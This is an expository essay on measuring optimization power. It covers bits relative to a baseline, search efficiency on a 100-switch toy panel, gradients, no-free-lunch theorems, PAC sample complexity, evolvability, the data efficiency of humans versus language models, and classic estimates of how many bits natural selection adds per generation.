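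If expected utility falls below the baseline's, the score is minus the smallest divergence between the actual outcome distribution and any distribution with at least the baseline's expected utility. If the eight equally likely outcomes in the earlier example are worth 1 to 8 points, the process that always produces the worst outcome has a score of −1, although its KL divergence from the baseline is 3 bits.

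A single switch that is right half the time by default shows what happens without requirement 6. A method that gets it right 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits, and doing nothing scores 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them makes the switch right 70% of the time, which scores 0.13 bits rather than the average of the two scores, 0.37. As a result, Garrabrant's measure can score a distribution of outcomes but can't give each outcome its own score. The order of comparison also matters. In the formula that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give, the baseline probabilities are the weights, so getting the switch right every time scores infinity, but it scores 1 bit if the order is reversed.

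Even a measure that doesn't depend on the units of utility may not allow fair comparisons between different goals. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined giving an easy task to one agent and an impossible task to an identical one. The measure could rate them equal because they are the same agent, or rate the first higher because it succeeds. The commenter thought utility-based comparisons should be limited to agents with the same utility function. That would exclude most comparisons between natural selection and engineering.

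### Is there a right baseline?

All of these measures except Wentworth's need a baseline. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right one "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline should reflect this. But to assign the right probabilities, we would already have to know what makes one task harder than another, which is close to what we wanted to measure. A related complaint was that bits depend on an observer's beliefs. Someone who fully understood an optimizer would find its results unsurprising, so it would seem to no longer count as an optimizer.

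The defenders replied that any surprise is relative to a prior (the probabilities someone assigns beforehand), and that the relevant prior describes the world without the optimizer. One gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits, however well we understand how it works. If this seems too subjective, we can run an experiment with and without the robot. Another commenter argued that any measure said to need no prior will turn out to be equivalent to one that uses some prior.

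The reply answers the complaint about understanding the optimizer, but it doesn't settle which baseline to use. An experiment can show how often a room tidies itself, but nobody can rerun the history of life without selection. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to estimate. Someone who puts the chance of a tidy room at one in a million would give the robot about 20 bits, and someone who puts it at one in a billion would give it about 30, although both are almost certain that the room would stay untidy.

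Giving simpler possibilities higher probabilities doesn't avoid the choice, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe them. Hibbard (2008) found a similar problem in Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence. The measure is defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, and it is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted.

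### Reporting a bit count

Anyone who publishes a bit count can make these choices visible by following a few rules:

- State the goal and whether you chose it before seeing the result. If you inferred it from the result, subtract the bits needed to describe it.
- Describe the baseline as a situation, such as "the same population without selection", and use comparable baselines for everything you rank.
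- Say what you counted as one possibility, such as a sequence, a shape, a set of weights or a function.
- Give the average score of the baseline itself. For a continuous range of outcomes with no ties, it is about 1.4 bits, so a score of 2 is unimpressive.
- Say when you measured the outcome, because an optimizer that makes things worse at first may come out ahead later.
- If the result depends on chance, give the expected utility as well, where you know it.
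- Recalculate with at least one other reasonable baseline, and say whether the ranking changes.

A report following these rules would give optimizer B 12.2 bits with the panel's true defaults as the baseline and 80 bits with coin tosses as the baseline. It would also state that B ranks above A only with the coin-toss baseline.

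## Dividing by cost: search efficiency

Outcome bits don't measure how many attempts a result took. Search efficiency accounts for this by comparing the quality of a result with the resources used to find it. The simplest version divides outcome bits by the number of evaluations. The panel of 100 switches shows how much this ratio can vary, because every method described here reaches the same perfect setting, worth 100 bits.

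### Solving the panel

Random guessing takes about 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations on average. A searcher can do far better by flipping one randomly chosen switch at a time and undoing the flip if the score falls. When k switches are wrong, the chance that the next flip corrects one is k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k flips on average. Starting with 50 wrong switches, the total is:

100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450

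*Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) proves that starting from a random position, instead of one exactly half right, lowers this total by only about half a flip.

Testing each switch in turn takes at most 101 evaluations, one for the starting position and one for each switch, and is faster because it never retests a switch. A method with two "parents" can get part of this benefit without keeping a list of finished switches. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, describes one that keeps two settings that agree on every solved switch and differ on all the others. It picks one of the two at random and flips a switch on which they differ. Half of these flips are right, so it needs about 200 evaluations. Methods that only mutate one earlier setting at a time, and treat all switches alike, need at least about 435.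 Doerr warns that the two-parent method is tailored to this kind of problem.

Any method that uses only scores also needs a minimum number of evaluations. A score is one of 101 values, so it provides at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. Identifying one of 2¹⁰⁰ settings takes 100 bits. A theorem in Doerr's survey uses this to show that every such method needs an average of at least 15 evaluations on at least one possible panel.

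| Method | Evaluations | Outcome bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Flipping random switches | 449 | 0.22 |
| Two parents | about 200 | 0.5 |
| Testing each switch in turn | 101 | 0.99 |
| Lower bound | 15 | 6.7 |

The lower bound depends on how much information each evaluation returns. Suppose the switches are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on, and the searcher knows which is worth what. The searcher can then write one score in binary to see which switches are right, so two evaluations are enough. But many evolutionary algorithms use only the ranking of candidates, and Doerr reports that any method limited to rankings needs more than 99 evaluations on this panel.

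These averages hide large changes in efficiency during a search. When switches are flipped at random, going from 50 right to 90 takes about 157 flips and adds 55 bits, while getting the last ten right takes another 293 flips and adds 44 bits. A good start therefore reduces the number of flips by less than its share of the bits. With a million switches, a setting that is 99% right has about 92% of the available bits, but starting from it reduces the number of flips only from 13.7 million to 9.8 million. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Analysis When Starting With a Good Solution* (2020) notes a similar result for a simple evolutionary algorithm, in which a 99% start doesn't change the main term of the running time.

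The ranking can even depend on the target. Random guessing needs about five attempts to reach a score of 55, while flipping random switches from a score of 50 needs about ten. An efficiency figure therefore has to include the target.

### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent can solve a version of the panel with dials that turn from 0 to 1 instead of switches. A dial at 0.7 earns 0.7 points if the right position is 1, and 0.3 points if it is 0. The slope of the score is +1 for every dial that should go up and −1 for every dial that should go down. One gradient therefore gives the right direction for all 100 dials, and turning each dial as far as it will go in that direction solves the panel.

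This beats the lower bound of 15 because calculating a gradient requires the formula for the score, not just scores. In this toy problem, the formula contains the answers, so the gradient reveals them directly. A neural network's loss formula contains the training examples but not the best weights. Its gradient gives only the downhill direction from the current weights, so training takes many steps.

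Backpropagation calculates the gradient efficiently. A computer calculates the loss as a long series of simple operations and saves the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the loss, calculating how sensitive the loss is to each value. If one operation was z = xy, the sensitivity to x is y times the sensitivity to z, and the sensitivity to y is x times the sensitivity to z. Each multiplication on the way forward requires two on the way back, plus some additions, however many parameters the network has. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that calculating a full gradient takes at most a small constant multiple of the operations in the original calculation. In a typical network, calculating the loss and its gradient together takes about three times as much computation as the loss alone, plus memory for the saved values. Estimating the same gradient by changing a billion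 weights one at a time would take a billion and one evaluations of the loss.

Backpropagation needs a differentiable calculation from start to finish. A crash test or the life of a wolf produces a result but no gradient.

Methods that use only scores can estimate a slope by moving all the parameters slightly in a random direction and comparing the scores before and after. Each comparison gives the slope in one direction out of n, where n is the number of parameters. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) functions, such methods usually need at most n times as many steps as gradient methods. If the function is also smooth, basic gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of the minimum, and the random method needs a number proportional to n/ε.

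In *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (2015), John Duchi and colleagues studied noisy problems, where each evaluation uses a random sample, as when a network trains on a few examples at a time. They assumed that the searcher can score two nearby points on the same sample, so that most of the noise cancels. After the same number of steps, the error is then at most about √n times larger than with gradients. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, reaching the same error takes about n times as many steps. They also proved that no other method can do much better under these conditions. If each sample allows only one evaluation, the noise doesn't cancel and the gap can be larger.

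These are guarantees for the hardest problems of each kind, and the penalty is much smaller when few directions matter. Suppose there are a million dials but only 100 affect the score. A random nudge to all of them changes the score only through those 100, so the search progresses as it would with 100 dials, and the penalty is about 100 instead of a million. Searchers that change one thing at a time don't get this benefit. If 100 of a million switches are connected and 50 of those are wrong, flipping switches at random would take about 4.5 million flips to correct them all.

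The saving also requires that useless movement consume no resources. A commenter on *Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* points out that a bacterium swimming in a straight line uses energy roughly in proportion to the distance it travels. Such a searcher uses energy even when it moves in directions that don't matter.

### Selection as a natural-gradient step

The equation that Grimmer cites from quantitative genetics treats selection as gradient ascent. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show how such an equation follows from the standard one for selection in a very large population:

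dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate and F is the population's average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average increase their share. If type i has trait value xᵢ, the average trait μ changes at the rate of the sum of pᵢxᵢ(fᵢ − F), which is the covariance between the trait and fitness. When the traits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this equals:

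dμ/dt = V∇F

∇F is the slope of average fitness with respect to the average traits, and V is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. Suppose leg length in wolves has a variance of 4 cm², ear length has a variance of 1 cm², and the two vary independently. If an extra centimetre of either raises the growth rate by 0.01 per generation, average leg length grows by 0.04 cm per generation and average ear length by 0.01 cm, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would change both equally.

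Multiplying by V makes this a natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the population's distribution instead of by how far the parameters move. For example, a shift of 1 cm barely changes the distribution when members of the population differ by metres, but changes it greatly when they differ by a millimetre.

Strong selection can even resemble Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a function to jump towards its peak. Otwinowski and LaMont show that after selection for a time t, the average has moved by:

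(V⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹∇f

C is the curvature of the fitness function, and ∇f is its slope at the starting average. For one trait with an average of 0, a variance of 1, a peak at 10 and a curvature of 1, the average reaches 5 at t = 1 and 9 at t = 9.

This works only if the population already contains individuals near the peak. In a population of 1,000, the most extreme member would probably have a trait value near 3.2, and selection alone can't move the average past it. Selection also uses up variation, and when V reaches zero, selection stops. Further progress depends on mutation and recombination, which the equation leaves out, along with chance. In one standard model that Otwinowski and LaMont cite, a new type with a 1% fitness advantage has a 99% chance of dying out.

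Selection takes a step of the same form as a gradient method, but it also needs as many evaluations as a method that uses only scores. Backpropagation calculates the slope from a formula, whereas selection relies on an estimate based on how many offspring the members of a population leave.

### No free lunch

An efficiency ranking on the switch panel may not hold on other problems. David Wolpert and William Macready gave the most general version of this warning in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function that assigns a score to each candidate. If all these functions count equally and no method tests the same candidate twice, then for any two methods a and b:

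Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

The sums run over all functions f, and d is any list of scores from the first m tests. Averaged over all functions, every method therefore has the same chance of producing any given list of scores. This is because, when all functions are equally likely, the scores already seen carry no information about the others, so climbing uphill is on average no better than climbing downhill. For example, with three candidates and possible scores of 0 and 1, there are eight functions, and any method finds a 1 within two tests on six of them.

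The theorem also holds for smaller sets of functions if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another function in the set. One such set consists of the panels that light up only when every switch is right. Doerr shows that every method that avoids repeats needs about 2⁹⁹ evaluations on average for these panels. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary panel, because settings that differ by one switch always have scores that differ by one, and shuffling the scores would destroy this pattern.

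Most real problems have patterns too, so the theorem doesn't show that natural selection, gradient descent and engineering are equally good in practice. It does mean that nobody can rank them by efficiency without specifying the problems. A small change to the panel can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method flips a single random switch at a time, and a second flips each switch with probability 1/100, so that it sometimes flips two or more at once. On the ordinary panel, the second method needs more than twice as many tests. But if every setting with exactly 99 switches right scores 0, the first method gets stuck at 98, because correcting either remaining switch lowers the score. The second method can still finish by flipping both at once, which takes about 27,000 tests.

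The theorem counts only evaluations, and it applies to methods that don't know the function. *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?* (Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter) contrasts this setting with "open-box" problems, where the optimizer knows the function and can use its properties. Backpropagation and an engineer's wiring diagram depend on such knowledge.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

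The lower bound of 15 evaluations assumes that information is the limiting resource, and that 100 bits of optimization require 100 bits of observation. Wentworth asked whether observing one more bit can ever allow more than one more bit of optimization.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a result of this kind. They measured control by the reduction in a system's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify its state. Their limit is:

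entropy reduction ≤ best reduction without observing + information observed

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make either position more likely. If it looks first, it gains 1 bit of information and can flip the switch only when it's down. The switch then always ends in the up position, so its entropy falls by 1 bit.

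The limit applies to the total, not to each successive bit. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer secretly picks one of 32 five-digit binary strings. The player enters a string, and the computer outputs 00000 if it matches and the secret string if it doesn't. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. Without seeing any of the secret digits, the player can lower the entropy to 4.94 bits at best. Seeing two of the digits lowers it only to about 4.6, but seeing the other three as well lowers it to zero.

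*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that the theorem's blind term is the largest entropy reduction blind control could achieve across all starting distributions, which may be much larger than what it could achieve from the actual one. The theorem also covers only one step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak" because that version shows only that some strategy obeys the limit. Low entropy, like a high KL divergence, also doesn't imply a good outcome.

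Wentworth's question used a different measure, the number of bits of an arbitrary goal that an agent can impose on the outcome. By this measure, observing one bit can let an agent control many more. Suppose a machine writes any million-bit message to a target, but only if the user enters the right 50-bit password. A user who has to guess succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and so controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who has seen the password controls a million bits. If the machine instead accepts a message only when its last bit matches a hidden bit, seeing that one bit raises the user's control from about half a million bits to almost a million.

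*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* accepts the counterexample but argues that the user also needs to know how the machine works. It models the world as a string of bits governed by reversible rules. In a world of a million bits, naming one location takes 20 bits, and a rule that changes one target bit has to name four locations. Separate rules for 1,000 target bits would take 80,000 bits to write out, far more than the optimization they allow. But if the rules follow a regular pattern, a loop can describe them all in about 90 bits. A few bits of observation can therefore allow many bits of optimization in a world with regular laws, so there is no fixed ratio between the two.

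### Choosing the denominator

Counting evaluations is easy, but it leaves out the computation done between them. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group in a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else. In a network of 1,000 people, a method can test every pair, work out the answer and check it, which takes 499,501 evaluations. Working out the answer may take exponential time, but it adds nothing to the count.

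Counting generations is natural for evolution, but it favours large populations. For methods that use only mutation, Doerr reports a lower bound on the total number of evaluations that grows roughly as λn/log λ when λ, the number of candidates per generation, is large. On a large panel, raising λ from a thousand to a million would at best roughly halve the number of generations, while multiplying the evaluations by about 500.

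Time, energy and money can each produce a different order. Suppose a test of the switch panel takes one minute, costs $1 and uses 0.01 kWh, and four teams try to solve it:

- The first flips random switches on one panel.
- The second rents 101 identical panels at $10 each, tests the starting position and every single flip simultaneously, and then checks the answer.
- The third tests 30 random settings, works out the answer on a 1 kW computer in 24 hours at $2 an hour, and checks it. Thirty is what the best formula for large panels gives for 100 switches.
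- The fourth is an engineer who opens the panel and traces the wiring for eight hours at $100 an hour, using about 100 watts of bodily energy, and tests the result once.

| Team | Evaluations | Time | Energy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 449 | 7.5 hours | 4.5 kWh | $449 |
| 101 panels | 102 | 2 minutes | 1.0 kWh | $1,112 |
| Random settings and a computer | 31 | 24.5 hours | 24.3 kWh | $79 |
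| Engineer | 1 | 8 hours | 0.8 kWh | $801 |

The engineer ranks first on evaluations and energy, and the team with 101 panels ranks first on time. The team with the computer ranks first on money but last on time and energy. All four results are worth 100 bits, so the order depends entirely on the denominator. Researchers who compare language models by bits per FLOP are also choosing a denominator.

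The engineer's figures also leave out years of training, and someone who already had the answers would need only one evaluation and no time at all. Alpcan and colleagues propose a measure that charges for such knowledge. They define the difficulty of a problem as the smallest possible value of:

length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)

The program has to output a proof that its answer is correct, so it can't just print a lucky guess. For a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and no useful structure, storing the answer makes the program about 100 bits longer. Searching for it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which also adds about 100 to the total. The formula therefore treats stored knowledge and search as interchangeable, and one more bit of knowledge counts the same as doubling the running time. Applying the formula to natural selection or engineering would require estimating how many bits a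 genome or an engineering education contributes to a particular solution.

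## Counting examples: sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of examples or experiences a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It differs from the number of evaluations, because a learner can check a billion candidate rules against the same hundred examples.

The usual definition of sample complexity comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) describes a learner that sees m random inputs, each labeled yes or no by an unknown rule, and then outputs a hypothesis about that rule. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source.

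If the learner considers a finite set H of hypotheses, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. A hypothesis with an error above ε matches one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and matches all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such hypothesis in H matches them all is therefore below |H|e^(−εm). Keeping this at or below δ requires:

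m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, ln|H| is 69.3. For 10% error and 99% confidence, m is 10 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 740 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about seven examples, so the number of examples required grows with the number of bits needed to single out one hypothesis.

The bound assumes that H contains the true rule, that every label is correct, and that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the later test. It also assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits all the examples, however much computation that takes. The bound guarantees that 740 examples are sufficient, but fewer may be enough.

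### Evolution as a restricted learner

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a PAC learner that never sees individual examples, only how well each candidate does overall. In a cell, the inputs might be whether each of n proteins is present, and the ideal function f gives the best response, such as whether to make another protein. Inputs and responses are all +1 or −1. If the genome encodes a rule r, and condition x occurs with probability D(x), the rule's performance is:

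Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

This is 1 if the rule always agrees with the ideal, 0 if it agrees half the time and −1 if it never does.

In each generation, the current rule produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant's average performance over s experiences estimates its true performance. If any mutants beat the current rule by at least a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the next rule is one that performs about as well as the current rule, possibly the current rule itself. A class of functions is evolvable if, for every ideal function in the class and any starting rule, this process gets within ε of perfect performance with probability above 1 − ε. The numbers of mutants, experiences and generations may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε, such as n²/ε.

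Suppose a lamp is wired to the panel of 100 switches, and the learner has to work out when it lights. Under an AND rule, it lights when every switch in a secret subset is up. Under a parity rule, it lights when an odd number of switches in that subset are up. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so 740 examples are enough to learn either kind of rule.

Valiant proved that AND rules are evolvable when all switch settings are equally likely. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one switch, so there are about n² mutants to test. Until the rule is close to the ideal, some of these mutants are detectably better than it. Parity rules are not evolvable, because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all settings. A subset that is wrong by one switch therefore has a performance of zero, the same as one that is wrong by fifty. Parity rules remain unevolvable even if the intermediate rules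 can be of other kinds.

A learner that sees individual examples can easily learn parity rules. Each example gives one equation about which switches matter, and the learner can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations. 107 random examples are enough for 99% confidence. By contrast, a theorem in Reyzin's survey implies that a learner that receives only averages, accurate to within 0.01, may need at least 6 × 10²⁵ of them.

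In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can master it with a polynomial number of correlational queries. A correlational query estimates only how well a proposed rule agrees with the labels, whereas a statistical query estimates an average over the examples, such as how often the lamp is lit when switch 7 is up. One direction of the proof is simple, because measuring fitness amounts to making a correlational query. For the other direction, Feldman designed mutations that carry out any such learner's queries, though real mutations may not work this way.

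When the distribution of inputs is fixed and known, a learner can learn the same classes with either kind of query. The two kinds differ when one method has to work for every distribution, and then the measure of fitness also matters. In *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), Feldman showed that no single method can evolve AND rules for every distribution under Valiant's measure. But in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), he proved that a single method can do so if rules can give graded answers and fitness depends on the squared error. Varun Kanade showed in 2011 that sexual reproduction can greatly reduce the number of generations needed when a learner can ask many of its queries at the same time.

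Gradient descent also uses averages, usually of the slope over many examples at each step. With large batches and limited precision, it behaves like a statistical-query learner, so it fails on parity rules too. An engineer who suspects a parity rule can write down the equations and solve them. Learners can therefore be ranked by their access to information, from evolution, which can learn the least, to a learner that can use individual examples in any way, which can learn the most.

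The order covers what each method can learn with feasible resources, but not how many examples it needs. In Valiant's proof for AND rules, the number of experiences per mutant grows with the sixth power of n/ε. With 100 switches (n) and 10% error (ε), that is about 10¹⁷, even if a constant the proof leaves unspecified is only 1. Evolution may need far fewer, but a class can count as evolvable and still need too many experiences to evolve in practice. The theory also assumes a fixed target. Valiant suggests that real evolution has many stages, each with a new evolvable target that happens to arise from the environment and the results of earlier stages.

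### People and language models

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the amount of language that people and language models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, but the difference is 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million-fold only at 200 trillion.

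Larger models need less data, but Patel calculates that this can't close the gap. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the loss is a constant plus A/N^0.34 plus B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When N and D are chosen to minimize the loss for a given amount of computation, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. D could then be smaller by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

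Readers who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site questioned the use of loss as the measure. One pointed out that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so equal loss isn't a fair standard, and suggested comparing how well each learns a language from material supplied in a prompt. Another noted that a small fall in loss might produce a large jump in the ability to learn new tasks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the focus on sample efficiency because Lambert thinks it directs research toward AI's weaknesses instead of its strengths. Patel agreed that scaling the current approach makes sense, but replied that the differences show what is still missing.

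The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models may go through the text ten times, with no limit on computation. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words, although only 100 million count toward its limit. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide as training went on.

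Imitating childhood more closely has helped less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children doesn't consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German. BabyLM entries that arranged their training text as a curriculum also gained little from it, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay on LessWrong. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge as a competition on specific tests of syntax, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had learned everything a child learns from the same number of words.

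Children also learn from what they see. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of data by age 12, about four times the 80 terabytes in a training text of 40 trillion tokens. Both Patel and the neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes reply that people born blind are just as intelligent. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would include the images that models train on.

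Another possible explanation is that children choose what to explore and ask about. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that ideal choices could in theory account for the whole gap, but that children's actual choices don't look especially informative.

### Whether a person's count starts at birth

People also start new tasks with a great deal of knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognize things like ladders and monsters. People then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. Similar changes to a smaller, related game had little effect on a learning program, because it hadn't relied on such knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge was learned since birth and how much was inherited.

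Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network, in reply to people who say that evolution was our pretraining and should be included in a person's count of examples. Peck and Waxman put the genome's raw size at about 700 megabytes. At least 7% of it is under selection that removes harmful changes. That comes to 49 megabytes by a simple count of sites, a method Peck and Waxman consider unreliable. A model with five trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the leading models, takes up five terabytes at one byte per parameter, which is about 7,000 times the size of the whole genome and 100,000 times the size of the selected part.

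The ranking depends on whether we count the information stored in the genome or the experiences of our ancestors. At two bytes per token, a person's 200 million tokens take up 400 megabytes, so adding the entire genome less than triples the total. But if we count each ancestor's life as another 200 million tokens, 200,000 lives match a model's 40 trillion. At 25 years per generation, that takes five million years for a single line of descent and 500 years for a population of 10,000.

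| What counts as the person's data | Person | Model | Who used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words since birth | 200 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Person, by 200,000 times |
| Words since birth and the raw genome | 1.1 gigabytes | 80 terabytes | Person, by 73,000 times |
| Signals from the eyes to age 12 | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Model, by 4 times |
| A million ancestors' lives | 200 trillion token equivalents | 40 trillion tokens | Model, by 5 times |

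There are two reasonable ways to account for evolution when counting the examples a person learns from. One is to count ancestors' lives, which measures the experience needed to produce a human learner, and the other is to count the genome, which measures the information a newborn inherits. Anyone who includes evolution in the count for people should include it for models too, since evolved people wrote the training text and designed the networks.

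A small genome could still save a lot of learning. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the brain's learning process and good internal goals for it, instead of storing knowledge directly. The PAC bound gives a rough estimate of how many examples such help could save. At 10% error, each bit that rules out half the hypotheses saves about seven examples, so 49 megabytes, or 392 million bits, could save up to 2.7 billion. This is over ten times the number of words a person hears by adulthood, but a tiny fraction of 40 trillion. The estimate is rough because the bound assumes independent examples with yes-or-no labels, and words in a text are not independent.

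### What counts as an example

The formal definition applies to any learner that receives labelled inputs, but engineers seldom learn that way. A crash test might count as one example, because the car passes or fails, or as a million, because 100 sensors each record 10,000 readings. A table of steel strengths may summarize thousands of tests by other people. Counting the table as one example makes engineers look extraordinarily efficient, but if we count every test behind it, we should also count the tests behind the textbooks, and there is no obvious place to stop. An engineer who calculates a beam's strength from known equations may need no new examples.

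Examples also differ in how much information they provide. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model learning from rewards on the longest tasks may gain less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens it generates. For evolution, an example could be a single encounter with a predator or an organism's whole life. Developers can count a model's training tokens exactly, and researchers can estimate the words a child hears fairly well, but nobody has a comparable record for our ancestors or for the engineering profession.

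Even an exact count predicts little about a new problem, because the PAC guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source. For example, 740 examples are enough to learn either an AND rule or a parity rule, but evolution can learn only the AND rule. Valiant's theory of evolvability is more useful for new problems because it predicts success or failure from the type of problem.

Byrnes proposes comparing how well people and programs drive after similar experience. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books, then practice driving for 30 hours. Byrnes argues that no existing program could then drive as well as a person, because otherwise companies would already have taken this easier route. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that a much larger version of an existing method, with about two years of varied driving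 experience, would have perhaps a 60% chance of matching a human driver.

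## Measuring natural selection

Since 1961, biologists have been estimating how many bits natural selection adds to a species each generation. Their estimates range from about a tenth of a bit to thousands. They disagree mainly about whether selection can improve many genes at once and about what to count as a bit.

### From deaths to bits

The estimates grew out of a count of deaths. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many individuals must die before a better variant of a gene replaces an older one throughout a population. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, retrace the calculation. Suppose that N individuals each carry one copy of the gene, that a fraction p of them have the better variant, and that the others have an extra chance s of dying young. Each generation then includes s(1 − p)N "selective deaths", which would not have happened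 if everyone had the better variant. These deaths raise p by about sp(1 − p), so raising p costs N/p deaths per unit. Adding up this cost from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives:

selective deaths = N × ln(1/p₀)

The total number of deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another doesn't depend on the strength of selection, s, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes longer to finish. If the new variant starts in one individual in 10,000, the replacement takes 9.2 deaths per member of the population. In species with two copies of each gene, the figure is 18.4, and Haldane allowed 20 to 30 to be safe. He guessed that a species could sustain selective deaths equal to only about 10% of its population per generation. At 30 deaths per member, one replacement would then use up all the selective deaths the species could sustain over 300 generations.

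The geneticist Motoo Kimura converted these deaths into bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that the result would occur by chance. A randomly chosen copy of the gene is the better variant with probability p₀ before selection and with certainty afterwards, so the replacement is worth log₂(1/p₀) bits, or 13.3 bits for a variant that starts at one in 10,000. This is Haldane's 9.2 deaths per member multiplied by 1.44, the factor that converts natural logarithms to base 2.

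At Haldane's limit of 0.1 selective deaths per member, selection would add 0.14 bits per generation. Kimura's own estimate was 0.199 selective deaths per member, which gives 0.29 bits. From this rate, he estimated that higher animals have accumulated around 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

In 1970 Warren Ewens pointed out a flaw in Haldane's limit. It compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every better variant then spreading, and such an individual probably doesn't exist. Matheson and colleagues describe how Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided this problem in 1971 by starting from the number of offspring. If each adult has k offspring and only one can survive to replace it, one variant can replace another at most once every ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations. Since each such replacement contributes log₂(1/p₀) bits, the limit is log₂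 k bits per generation, whatever the starting frequency. Haldane's 10% corresponds to k = 1.1, which allows one replacement every 97 generations and again gives 0.14 bits per generation.

The 10% was a rough guess, so Matheson and colleagues checked it against data on thale cress, a small weed. In an earlier experiment, Exposito-Alonso and other colleagues had grown 517 genetic types of the plant in eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective, depending on the conditions. These were experimental plots, and in the wild more plants would presumably die for reasons unrelated to their genes. But even a much higher figure would raise the limit only slightly, because the limit is a logarithm. If selection could choose the best one in every 20 offspring, the limit would be only 4.3 bits.

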